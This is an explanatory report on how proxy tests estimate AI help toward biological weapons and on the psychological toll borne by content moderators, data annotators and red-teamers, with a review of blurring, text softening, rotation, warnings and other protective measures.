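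Some tests come much closer to the real hazard. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used only the internet scored an average of 25%, and those who also had the model scored 63%. This is better evidence of practical help than a multiple-choice score, but it required people to write dangerous plans and experts to grade them, which again creates a record that could itself be dangerous. The trial is still a proxy, because nobody tried to carry out a plan.

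In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 novices harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference well within chance. Models that had outscored virologists on written questions did not make novices measurably better at completing the core sequence.

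That result is a reason not to treat a high proxy score as proof of danger, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers later estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

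### What a proxy can establish

A proxy that is good at ruling out danger can still be poor at proving it. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a proxy flags 19 of those 20 but also 48 of the 80 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| Cleared | 1 | 32 | 3% |

Most of the flagged models are harmless, but a cleared model is very likely to be safe. Developers have used proxies in a similar way. OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the danger.

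This works only while some models still fail the proxy. Anthropic reported in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that ruling out the next level of biological risk was becoming harder, partly because the model was approaching or exceeding high scores on the company's early proxies. Once every new model passes, the test can't rule out the risk for any of them, and developers have to use something closer to the real hazard.

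The reassuring 3% also depends on knowing that the proxy catches 19 dangerous models out of 20. To measure that, someone has to know from a source other than the proxy which models are dangerous. For abuse images, authorised testers could run the direct and indirect tests on the same models and see how often the results agree. A few such comparisons could show whether other developers can rely on the indirect test, so that fewer people would need to create the images. For biological weapons, nobody can responsibly make that comparison, so harmless laboratory work like Hong and colleagues' is about as close as a test can get.

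## How does judging harmful output affect the people who do it?

Most disturbing text and images are legal to generate, so developers can let a model produce them and have someone review the output. Although a program can score a virology quiz, a hate speech filter has to be trained on the judgments of people who have read hate speech.

Three kinds of AI work expose people to harmful material. Some annotators label disturbing text and images to train filters that recognise them. Others rate a chatbot's answers, for example by choosing the less harmful of two replies. Red-teamers write prompts to try to make the chatbot produce something it shouldn't. The jobs overlap. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who work with harmful content, and 25 of them combined at least two of content moderation, data labelling and red-teaming.

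Content moderators decide which posts to remove from social media, and researchers have measured their health more thoroughly than that of AI workers. Some moderators may have been training AI without knowing it. According to infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026), a Swiss news report, moderators had to watch the worst of social media for years, and nobody told them why. The headline says it was to train AI.

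### Playing the attacker

An annotator usually reads harmful text that somebody else wrote, whereas a red-teamer helps to create it. One red-teamer in the *AURA* study described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then sharing this with the team. When a red-teamer gets a harmful answer, they have to record it, judge how harmful it is and start again.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this cycle "interactional labor". They argue that it carries risks moderation doesn't, because the worker helps produce the material. Few people have studied red-teamers directly, so the paper draws on evidence from other professions.

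Actors also adopt roles that conflict with who they are. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees and began to notice similar symptoms in their daily lives. Other actors confused a character's thoughts with their own or had nightmares about the character's traumas. Therapists always have more suffering to deal with, and some develop compassion fatigue, a loss of compassion caused by their work. A red-teamer who has to keep thinking of new ways for a model to hurt people might too. Conflict photographers have to document what they see, and some think of disturbing images as radiation, where the damage depends on the dose.

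These comparisons suggest how red-teaming could harm people, but not how often it does. Therapists meet real victims and photographers see real deaths, while much of what a red-teamer gets from a chatbot is fiction. The closest parallel to taking part in harm comes from studies of American veterans. Those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. But red-teamers don't kill anyone, and they know they are talking to a machine.

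Pendse and colleagues therefore cite an experiment on simulated harm. In 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram published a study in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Slater and colleagues later repeated this in virtual reality, with a computer-generated woman who received a shock whenever she got a word-memory question wrong. The participants knew that she wasn't real, but they still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress and anxiety. Participants who communicated with her only through text also showed stress, but less.

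So knowing that harm is simulated doesn't fully prevent stress. The result for text is more relevant here, since eight of the nine red-teamers in the *AURA* survey worked with text. But stress during an experiment can pass by the evening, and this experiment doesn't show whether it would build up or fade in someone who did the work every week.

Red-teamers' accounts differ. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have done the work, wrote in the *Boston Globe* that it takes "a deep emotional toll". Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's red-teamers felt positive about the task when the company measured their wellbeing.

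### What red-teamers and annotators reported

The *AURA* study is the most detailed source on how red-teaming compares with other content work. Its researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran a survey and interviews between June and August 2023. Many participants did more than one job.

| | People | Moderated content | Labelled data | Red-teamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 67 | 51 | 36 | 9 |
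| Interviews | 22 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

The survey covered the hours and symptoms of 67 people. Of these, 41 spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating content. The median time spent on it without a break was 3.5 hours a day. Red-teamers had much less exposure, with medians of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours without a break.

On average, participants rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" (3.46 out of 5). Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare (2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale). People who spent longer with the content at a stretch tended to sleep worse. The length of these stretches accounted for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality (a correlation of 0.43), and weekly hours accounted for about 13%. But most participants spent nearly their whole working week on this content, so long hours could have disturbed their sleep whatever they were looking at.

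Although these averages were mild, some people described lasting changes. One could no longer watch or listen to anything that involved child endangerment or severe violence. Another felt less empathy, and a third felt both hardened and hypersensitive. Two kept going over past decisions outside work and felt guilty about them.

Zhang and colleagues also report moral injury, which is guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. Some of it came from the content itself and some from the adversarial side of red-teaming. The better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves, because success meant making it produce the most harmful output possible.

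Another interview supports this explanation. A red-teamer who worked from a prepared list of prompts found it reassuring not to have come up with them. The answers would have been just as unpleasant to read either way, so part of the burden seems to come from writing the prompts.

This evidence is thin, however. Only seven interviewees did any red-teaming, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of them felt worse about themselves when they succeeded. They later presented their findings to 14 content workers in two workshops, and moral injury was one of the three problems participants were least inclined to recognise. But only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so we can learn little about red-teamers from the workshops.

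Red-teamers were also less likely to have used professional support such as therapy. Five of the nine had, compared with 48 of all 67 participants. One interviewee didn't feel affected enough to go, while another said the sessions weren't open to people who worked for outside vendors. Low use can therefore mean that people are coping well or that they can't get help.

### The evidence from content moderators

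Studies of moderators use larger samples and standard psychological questionnaires. They often measure secondary trauma, or trauma-like symptoms from contact with other people's suffering. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) has one of the best samples, with survey responses from 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry.

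The researchers measured distress mainly with the CORE-10, which has ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the past week and is scored from 0 to 40. They compared the results with those from their earlier anonymous online surveys.

| | Earlier online surveys | One company, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score of 13 or more, which suggests clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
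| Low wellbeing, on a separate scale | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Pendse and colleagues cite Spence's research as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of 188 moderators surveyed. That is hard to reconcile with the 34.6% that Spence and DeMarco themselves report, so the lower figure is safer to use.

The questionnaire scores aren't diagnoses, but doctors at a Barcelona hospital did diagnose PTSD in one moderator. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes the case, which shows that the illness can be serious but not how common it is.

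The 2025 survey had no comparison group of similar workers who didn't moderate content. Spence and DeMarco instead cite a study of students in which 17.2% had moderate to severe distress. At that rate, about 28 of the 160 moderators would have had moderate to severe distress, but about 39 did. The gap is wider with 535 adults from the general population, who scored 4.7 on average, compared with 10.7 for the moderators. Neither group matches the moderators in age, country or working conditions, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much worse the moderators were doing.

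Comparing moderators with their colleagues is more informative. Those who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. Secondary trauma scores followed the same pattern. Almost the whole increase came with daily exposure, and the two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points on the CORE-10, although Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect. Exposure had no significant link with general wellbeing.

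The question about exposure also has a weakness, because it covered content that the moderators themselves found distressing. Someone who is already anxious may be upset by a video that doesn't bother a colleague, and would then report more exposure to the same material. Poor health could therefore explain part of the link.

To find out which comes first, researchers have to follow the same people over time. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated surveys of 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, whose main job was to review highly graphic material. All had access to the company's resilience training. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 21.1 in their first three months and 21.5 some months later. Among the 131 who also answered a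 third survey, after 11 to 16 months in the job, it was 21.2. None of these changes was significant. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and the satisfaction people took from helping others fell slightly.

These results are somewhat reassuring, but all the researchers worked for TaskUs, and there was no control group. TaskUs also screens applicants for traits that might put them at risk, so its moderators may be more resilient than most people. An average can also stay level while a few people fare much worse.

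### How much applies to AI work

Annotators and red-teamers see much of the same material as moderators, including hate speech, violence and sexual abuse. Active learning can make their work more similar, because it fills an annotator's queue with suspicious items, much as user reports fill a moderator's. Annotators who see distressing material every day therefore probably face a higher risk than those who rarely do.

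The size of the risk is harder to estimate for annotators and red-teamers, because the moderators' figures of 24% or 35% could be too high or too low for them. A moderator may have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and make thousands in a shift. An annotator may see fewer items but has to examine them more closely. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan annotator, told the news agency AFP that labelling crime scene photographs meant zooming in on dead people's wounds to trace their outlines (Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025)). Red-teamers in the *AURA* survey spent less than half as many hours with the material as most other participants, but they also had to play a part and write the prompts.

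### The Kenyan contract

The best-known case of harm to AI annotators comes from work on a filter for ChatGPT. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. For the *TIME* article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reviewed payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers.

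All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally. One kept having visions of a scene from a passage that described bestiality in front of a child. They found the counselling sessions rare and unhelpful, because management wanted them to be more productive. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

The two sides also disagreed about the workload. Okinyi, one of four former workers who later petitioned the Kenyan government to investigate, gave a higher figure than either, according to an account on the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's website. The last column assumes a nine-hour shift without breaks.

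| Source of the figure | Passages a day | Time for each passage |
|---|---|---|
| Sama | 70 | 7.7 minutes |
| Three workers who spoke to Perrigo | 150 to 250 | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes |
| Okinyi | Up to 700 | 46 seconds |

The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At the highest workload Okinyi reported, nobody could have read many of the longer ones in full. If the workers' numbers are right, the quality of their labels may have declined along with their health.

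Okinyi said the work also affected him outside working hours. After reading about rapists, he began to avoid people and imagine sinister stories about those around him. His pregnant wife told him he had changed, and left. OpenAI acknowledged in response to the petition that the workers had been in a "challenging work" setting (ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*).

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the labelling. Perrigo calculated that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 and said that the contract price also had to cover supervisors' salaries, benefits and other costs. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that exposure would be limited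 and that anyone could opt out without penalty.

Sama paid junior annotators a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for working with explicit material. In February 2022, it cancelled its contracts with OpenAI eight months early, soon after it had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate project. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions, while OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Most of the annotators moved to work that didn't pay the bonus, and others lost their jobs.

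Some workers had wanted to continue. When managers explained that they didn't want to expose staff to such content again, workers replied that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Cancelling the contract therefore also harmed the people it protected from further exposure. Their wish to continue doesn't mean that the harm was worth less than 70 dollars a month to them, because a person with no comparable job to go to may accept a serious risk for a small bonus.

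### Pay, secrecy and lawsuits since 2025

Similar complaints now come from several countries. Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day in Kenya labelling every frame of pornographic videos for an AI company. Asia then took a second job exchanging sexual messages with strangers as the human behind AI "sex bots", switching between male and female personas on an algorithm's instructions. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Asia developed insomnia, PTSD and sexual problems after months of this work. The second job resembles red-teaming in that it required playing somebody else. But because Asia did both jobs, we can't tell how much the role-play contributed to these problems.

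Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict secrecy agreements. Kanyugi, its vice-president, told AFP that nobody had offered support to people who labelled the crime scene photographs. In Colombia, Oskarina Fuentes works for five labelling platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents a task.

Conditions in the United States are better in absolute terms but still insecure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting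 for tasks, but only 30% of all respondents were paid for waiting time.

Some American workers have sued Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies. According to court documents seen by AFP, they accuse it of withholding pay, treating employees as contractors and exposing them to traumatic content without adequate safeguards. Some say they had to talk to a chatbot about topics such as "How to murder someone?", which is close to red-teaming. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases, but told AFP that workers always receive a warning about sensitive topics, can stop a task at any time, and have access to mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

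The right to stop is less useful to someone with an insecure income, because a worker who stops a disturbing task may have to wait, unpaid, for another.

Most of the legal action over psychological harm concerns moderation. Moderators for Meta have sued the company in countries including Spain, Kenya and Ghana. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to work, and a settlement by Meta with moderators who accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the dispute in Nairobi was still ongoing in November 2026. Such cases may become harder to bring in Kenya. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, reports that Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability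 for labour and human rights violations. A group of 35 workers has challenged the bill in court.

Secrecy makes it difficult to learn how common these problems are. Pendse and colleagues point out that moderators and red-teamers often sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their work. The four workers in the *TIME* investigation spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask participants to name their employers, which protected participants' identities but made it impossible to compare employers.

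### Is the material really the cause?

An annotator's distress may come from the content, from low pay and long hours, or from something that began before the job. People with complaints may also be more likely to take part in a study, which would make the work look more harmful than it is.

Self-selection can't explain away the distress in Spence and DeMarco's company survey, because only about 40 moderators didn't answer. The rate of moderate to severe distress was 24% among those who answered. For the whole company, it would be about 20% if none of the 40 were in such distress and about 40% if all of them were. No such range can be calculated for the earlier online surveys, because nobody knows how many moderators saw the questionnaire and ignored it.

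Pay and insecurity are harder to rule out as causes of distress. Sama left content moderation in March 2023, and its annotators now label data for clients in areas such as self-driving cars, retail and farming. Fairwork interviewed 32 recent or current workers in Kenya and Uganda and still found people under severe strain. One image annotator said that after a shift "you feel like your brain has been locked in a tiny container". Others described debt, constant monitoring and unpaid gaps between short contracts, and said they were afraid to complain. Fairwork gave Sama 3 points out of 10. Sama had agreed to the assessment but refused access to its sites, so the researchers recruited workers through unions, worker organisations and social media, which may have attracted the unhappiest workers. Sama responded with 22 changes or commitments, such as paying workers for time in compulsory wellness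 sessions.

Even Kanyugi, who described the crime scene photographs, blames anxiety and depression among annotators on working up to 20 hours a day. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 89 moderators had previously worked in customer support, handling players' accounts and questions about games. Half said their wellbeing had improved since the move, although moderation is the more disturbing job. Spence and DeMarco think the company's tailored support for moderators may be the reason. The answers come only from people who had stayed, but they show that exposure to disturbing material doesn't always outweigh the other conditions of a job.

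The best evidence that low pay doesn't explain all the harm is that workers' symptoms reflect the material they judged. Low wages can cause insomnia and depression, but they don't explain why a worker keeps seeing a scene from a text. Okinyi became suspicious of people after reading about rapists. In Cockerell (2025), *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, Mojez, a former moderator who had expected a customer service job in a call centre, describes passing strangers in the street and wondering whether they could do what the people in the videos had done. The comparison of daily and less frequent exposure also suggests that pay isn't the whole explanation, because everyone in it worked for the same company and the analysis took account of sex, age, location and time in the job.

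Some participants in the *AURA* study found the work worthwhile. One called it "a bit rewarding" to know that it kept vulnerable users safe, and another was motivated by reports of how many children the work had helped to save. People can be proud of a job that also gives them nightmares, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that the work is harmless.

Studies of current workers can also miss the people who suffered most, because they may already have left. The TaskUs study included only people who answered both the first and second surveys, so it excluded anyone who left within the first few months. Readers can use the published averages to compare the 131 people who answered all three surveys with the 180 who didn't answer the third.

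| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress, answered all three | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Secondary traumatic stress, no third survey | 21.8 | 22.3 | – |
| Burnout, answered all three | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Burnout, no third survey | 18.0 | 19.4 | – |

The people who dropped out of the data had been slightly worse off from the beginning, and their burnout had risen faster. The differences are small, and Savio and colleagues don't know why these people are missing. Some had started too late to reach a third survey. But we would expect this pattern if struggling people tended to leave, and their absence makes the later averages look better than they should.

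Evidence about red-teamers is much scarcer. In 2023, when red-teaming AI systems was not yet an established full-time profession, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nine people who did it. Even if none of the nine had shown serious symptoms, the true rate among red-teamers could have been as high as 28%. A single survey also can't detect harm that takes years to appear. To measure that, researchers would have to assess red-teamers before they start and follow them for several years, even if they quit.

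## What protects these workers, and at what cost to accuracy?

Employers can try to reduce exposure by limiting how much disturbing material workers see, how severe it is or how long they spend with it. They can also prepare workers beforehand or support them afterwards. Software can make the material less severe without changing anyone's hours or pay, and several experiments have tested this.

### Blurred and grey images

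Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, proposed blurring the images that moderators review and planned an experiment to test this. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested blurring and greyscale with Google moderators during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks. For the next two weeks, 76 of them saw images in greyscale and 37 saw them blurred, though they could restore the original when needed.

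Greyscale raised the moderators' positive mood, and they still caught the most violent images. Blurring irritated them and lowered their positive mood. Neither changed their negative feelings. Because the moderators saw ordinary images first and knew what had changed, their mood may have improved partly because they expected greyscale to help.

*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) gave people finer control over the blur. Its participants were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rather than professional moderators. Each worker labelled nine images as sexual, violent or safe, using one of six displays, then answered questions about how they would feel if this were their job.

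| Display | Accuracy compared with normal images | Would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur, adjustable with a slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to clear a small area | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to clear a small area briefly | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

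A strong fixed blur made the work seem less draining but made the labels much less accurate. With the hover display, people were as accurate as with normal images and no slower, and they expected to find it significantly less exhausting. But the six displays didn't differ significantly in comfort or in the balance of good and bad feelings. A session with nine images also can't show how someone would feel after a month.

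Fixed blurring brought no such benefit in a 2023 experiment. In it, 309 online workers judged 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, in normal, blurred or grey versions assigned at random. All three groups became about equally anxious and had about the same number of unwanted memories of the images in the minutes afterwards. People who saw the blurred versions reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may be why blurring didn't help. Accuracy hardly changed either, probably because the blur was mild enough to leave the images recognisable.

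Another 365 people chose which version of the images to see, an option Facebook began offering its moderators in 2019, according to Das and colleagues. About 70% chose normal images, half of them because they wanted to judge accurately. Most of those who chose blurred or grey images thought this made the task less distressing, but their mood and anxiety worsened about as much as everyone else's. Workers' own opinion of a protective tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool protects them.

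These later tests don't rule out a benefit from the hover display, because they used a fixed blur. Hovering takes little effort and didn't reduce accuracy, so the display may be worth offering even though its benefit is uncertain. It won't suit every task. An annotator who has to trace the outline of a wound needs to see all of it, and a blur could hide the small gap that shows a robot is losing its grip on a cup.

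Video may need different treatment. *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* describes tests of six techniques for video moderators. Turning the footage into a cartoon reduced negative emotions, and so did showing pleasant videos in between.

### Softened text

Blurring makes text unreadable, so Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, changed the words instead. They asked 80 people to moderate 100 comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. Eleven participants had some experience as moderators. One group of 20 read the original comments. The software hid the target of each insult from a second group and paraphrased offensive expressions for a third. The fourth group saw both changes but could click to see the original words.

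| Version | Mood afterwards | Average severity rating | Accuracy | Hateful comments removed | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.95 | 3.94 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 2.70 | 3.56 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
| Insults paraphrased | 0.20 | 3.66 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals available | −0.30 | 3.58 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

All four groups had started with an average mood between 10 and 12, so every group felt much worse afterwards. The differences between groups in mood, accuracy and hateful comments removed could all be due to chance. But with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or a loss of a few points in accuracy.

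Here too, people felt more protected than the measurements suggest. In the group that read paraphrases, 75% agreed that the changes protected them emotionally. But they took 44% longer than readers of the original comments, partly because they tried to work out what the writer had actually said. Park and colleagues suggest that this longer exposure may have cancelled out the benefit of the software's milder wording.

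The severity ratings matter most for training AI. All three protected groups made similar removal decisions to people who read the original comments, but rated the hateful ones as significantly less severe. A developer who needs only the removal decisions might accept that difference, but a reward model trained on the severity ratings would learn to score hate speech as milder than people who read the original would.

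Hiding a comment's target can also remove the information needed to label it. One participant explained that a comment blaming criminals for embarrassing the country would be acceptable, while the same comment about another group could be hateful. Software that softens insults must also detect them first, which already requires some of the knowledge annotators are supposed to provide.

### Breaks, rotation and shorter hours

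Pleasant breaks have had mixed results. They helped people who were labelling car accidents in the video experiment. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) tested cute and relaxing images during breaks from moderating racist, sexist and threatening text, and the images made no difference to how people felt.

The case for limiting hours rests mainly on surveys. The *AURA* study linked long stretches to worse sleep, but it did not assign people to longer or shorter ones. Rotation spreads exposure over more people without reducing the total, so it helps only if several small doses do less harm than one large dose.

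Spence and DeMarco's survey suggests that rotating workers might reduce distress. Daily exposure was associated with 4.7 points of added distress, and weekly or monthly exposure with only about 0.2. If exposure caused these differences, replacing one daily worker with five people who each worked one day a week would cut the total added distress from 4.7 points to about 1 (5 × 0.2). If exposure explains only part of the differences, rotation would achieve less.

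Rotation also makes labels more expensive. Consider a hypothetical project that needs 400 hours of labelling, plus 10 hours of training for each annotator. Ten annotators who label for 40 hours each need 500 paid hours in total. Forty annotators who label for 10 hours each need 800, which is 60% more for the same number of labels. A larger team may also interpret the instructions less consistently unless it spends more time on calibration.

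### Do content warnings reduce distress?

A warning takes a minute to write, but it doesn't seem to make the material less upsetting. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined the results of 12 studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* summarises the main results:

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|
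| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | Higher |
| Distress, fear or anxiety afterwards | 9 | No difference |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | No overall increase |
| Understanding a text | 3 | No difference |

Results were mixed on whether warnings led people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances a warning made people more likely to look. Bridgland points out that people typically learn from a warning that they may be upset, but not what to do about it. Training in managing emotions might make warnings more useful, but researchers are still studying this.

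Changing the tone of the warning doesn't seem to help either. In *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, 123 undergraduates read a passage about physical and sexual assault after a positive, negative or neutral warning. Their distress was highest straight after reading and had fallen two days later, whichever warning they received. Students who probably had PTSD were more distressed throughout.

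These experiments lasted minutes or days and didn't involve people who label such material for a living. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, notes that studies have defined and used warnings differently, which makes their results hard to compare. It also describes the argument that warnings let people choose what to see. That is a better reason to warn annotators, because even if a warning doesn't make a text less upsetting, it tells them what they would be agreeing to do for the money.

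### What workers learn before they accept a task

On crowdsourcing websites, the person who posts a task usually decides what to disclose. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 of these task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities. All had posted tasks with sensitive content, such as hate speech or graphic violence, and nine had asked workers to write prompts that would provoke harmful output.

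The designers mostly judged risk by intuition. One assumed that people who use the internet a lot were already desensitised. Another considered how much of the material was negative, and a third agreed on a limit with colleagues. Some recognised a risk only after workers complained. One designer was surprised when a worker said a task had given him PTSD.

The designers' warnings varied just as much. Some thought an honest description of the task was enough. One added keywords such as "toxicity" to the listing, and another mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was. The most explicit named hate speech or warned that the task could cause fear and depression. One described a project on sensitive topics as collecting opinions about a computer system, because a fuller description might have influenced the answers.

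Qian and colleagues trace this variation to personal ethics, employers, websites and professional customs. Prolific, a crowdsourcing website, asks designers whether a study contains disturbing content, and one designer found it easier to add warnings there than on Mechanical Turk. One company had a department that checked every task before release. At another, a designer expected "no consequences" for failing to inform workers. All the academic designers said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

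An opt-out can also be less generous than it sounds. One designer told workers that they could leave at any time without harming their record, but they would lose their pay for the task. Another designer's website asked for feedback only from people who finished, so those who left because they were upset couldn't explain why. A third designer avoided a similar problem by showing a feedback form whenever someone tried to leave early.

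Paying people for the part of a task they completed would be fairer. The developer would then bear some of the cost of an upsetting task, and so would have a reason to describe it accurately.

### Borrowed protections for red-teamers

Red-teamers can't rely on softened text, because they have to read exactly what the model wrote. They also have to imagine what an attacker would ask. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend methods from other jobs that involve playing a role or facing suffering, but they cite no trial of these methods with red-teamers.

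| Measure | Where it comes from | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Practices for leaving a role, such as thinking of the attacker as a separate person | Actors | Descriptions of professional practice |
| A ritual before and after each session, such as imagining protective clothing | Journalists who work with traumatic images | Professional advice |
| Varied assignments | Social workers | Recommended to prevent compassion fatigue |
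| Ready-made prompts | Red-teaming | One red-teamer in the *AURA* study found them reassuring |
| Talking to colleagues | Content moderators | Linked to lower distress in a survey |
| Counselling | Content moderators | Distress was lower where it was available, but not significantly lower among those who used it |

Actors distinguish between leaving a role, which reminds them who they are, and debriefing, in which they discuss how it felt to play the part. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers who work from home could use a different computer profile or chat program for their attacks. Teams could also discuss how a successful attack felt, not just how it worked. Secrecy agreements usually cover the weaknesses that red-teamers find but may not cover their feelings, so red-teamers from different companies might be able to have these discussions together.

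The survey result on counselling doesn't show that it fails, because people who are already distressed are more likely to use it and could still be worse off than their colleagues even if it helped. Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared their employer would find out or didn't want to traumatise the counsellor. An independent service could address the fear about employers. Written exercises might suit people who don't want to describe what they saw.

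Ready-made prompts spare red-teamers from inventing cruel requests, but a fixed list tests only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Varied assignments avoid this drawback because red-teamers who work on hate speech one day and fraud the next can still invent their own requests, though they may need training in both subjects.

### When the most sensitive people leave

Several task designers worried that warnings and opt-outs would distort their data. One turned off Prolific's filter for workers who had agreed to sensitive tasks, because the project needed the reactions of people sensitive to the material. Another avoided screening to include marginalised people. Both choices may improve the labels, but they do so by exposing the people the material is most likely to hurt.

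Letting annotators opt out could change a comment's label. Suppose 100 annotators judge a comment, and 30 of them belong to the group it insults. Of those 30, 80% consider it harmful, compared with 40% of the other 70.

| Who answers | Call it harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 24 + 28 = 52 | 52% |
| Half of the insulted group opts out | 12 + 28 = 40 of 85 | 47% |

The majority now considers the comment acceptable, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer could restore the 52% by counting each of the 15 remaining members of the insulted group twice. But this correction works only if the people who stayed answer as those who left would have. If the people who were most hurt left first, the comment would still seem less harmful than it is.

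The developer could instead recruit more people from the insulted group and give each fewer comments. This would cost more, but it would keep the group's judgements in the data without asking anyone to read hundreds of insults. Warnings alone may also drive away fewer workers than designers fear, since the meta-analysis found that warnings seldom make people avoid the material, though paid workers who can choose other tasks might behave differently.

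Leaving workers unprotected can damage the data too. One task designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, and suspected that the workers were trying not to remember painful experiences. Qian and colleagues also spoke to designers who thought honest descriptions attracted more careful workers. These are impressions, and the designers didn't compare the same task with and without a warning.

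Repeated exposure could also change what an annotator considers harmful. One participant who read the unsoftened comments in Park and colleagues' experiment began to wonder whether the baseball players being insulted had really done something wrong. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of moderators who adopted fringe views from the content they reviewed. An annotator who comes to share such views, or no longer notices an insult, will label similar material as acceptable, and the AI system will learn from those labels.

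Distress may make red-teamers less inventive. Pendse and colleagues cite research showing that persistent, uncontrollable stress can limit creativity. They suggest that better mental health support might therefore help red-teamers find more weaknesses, but present this as a question for future research.

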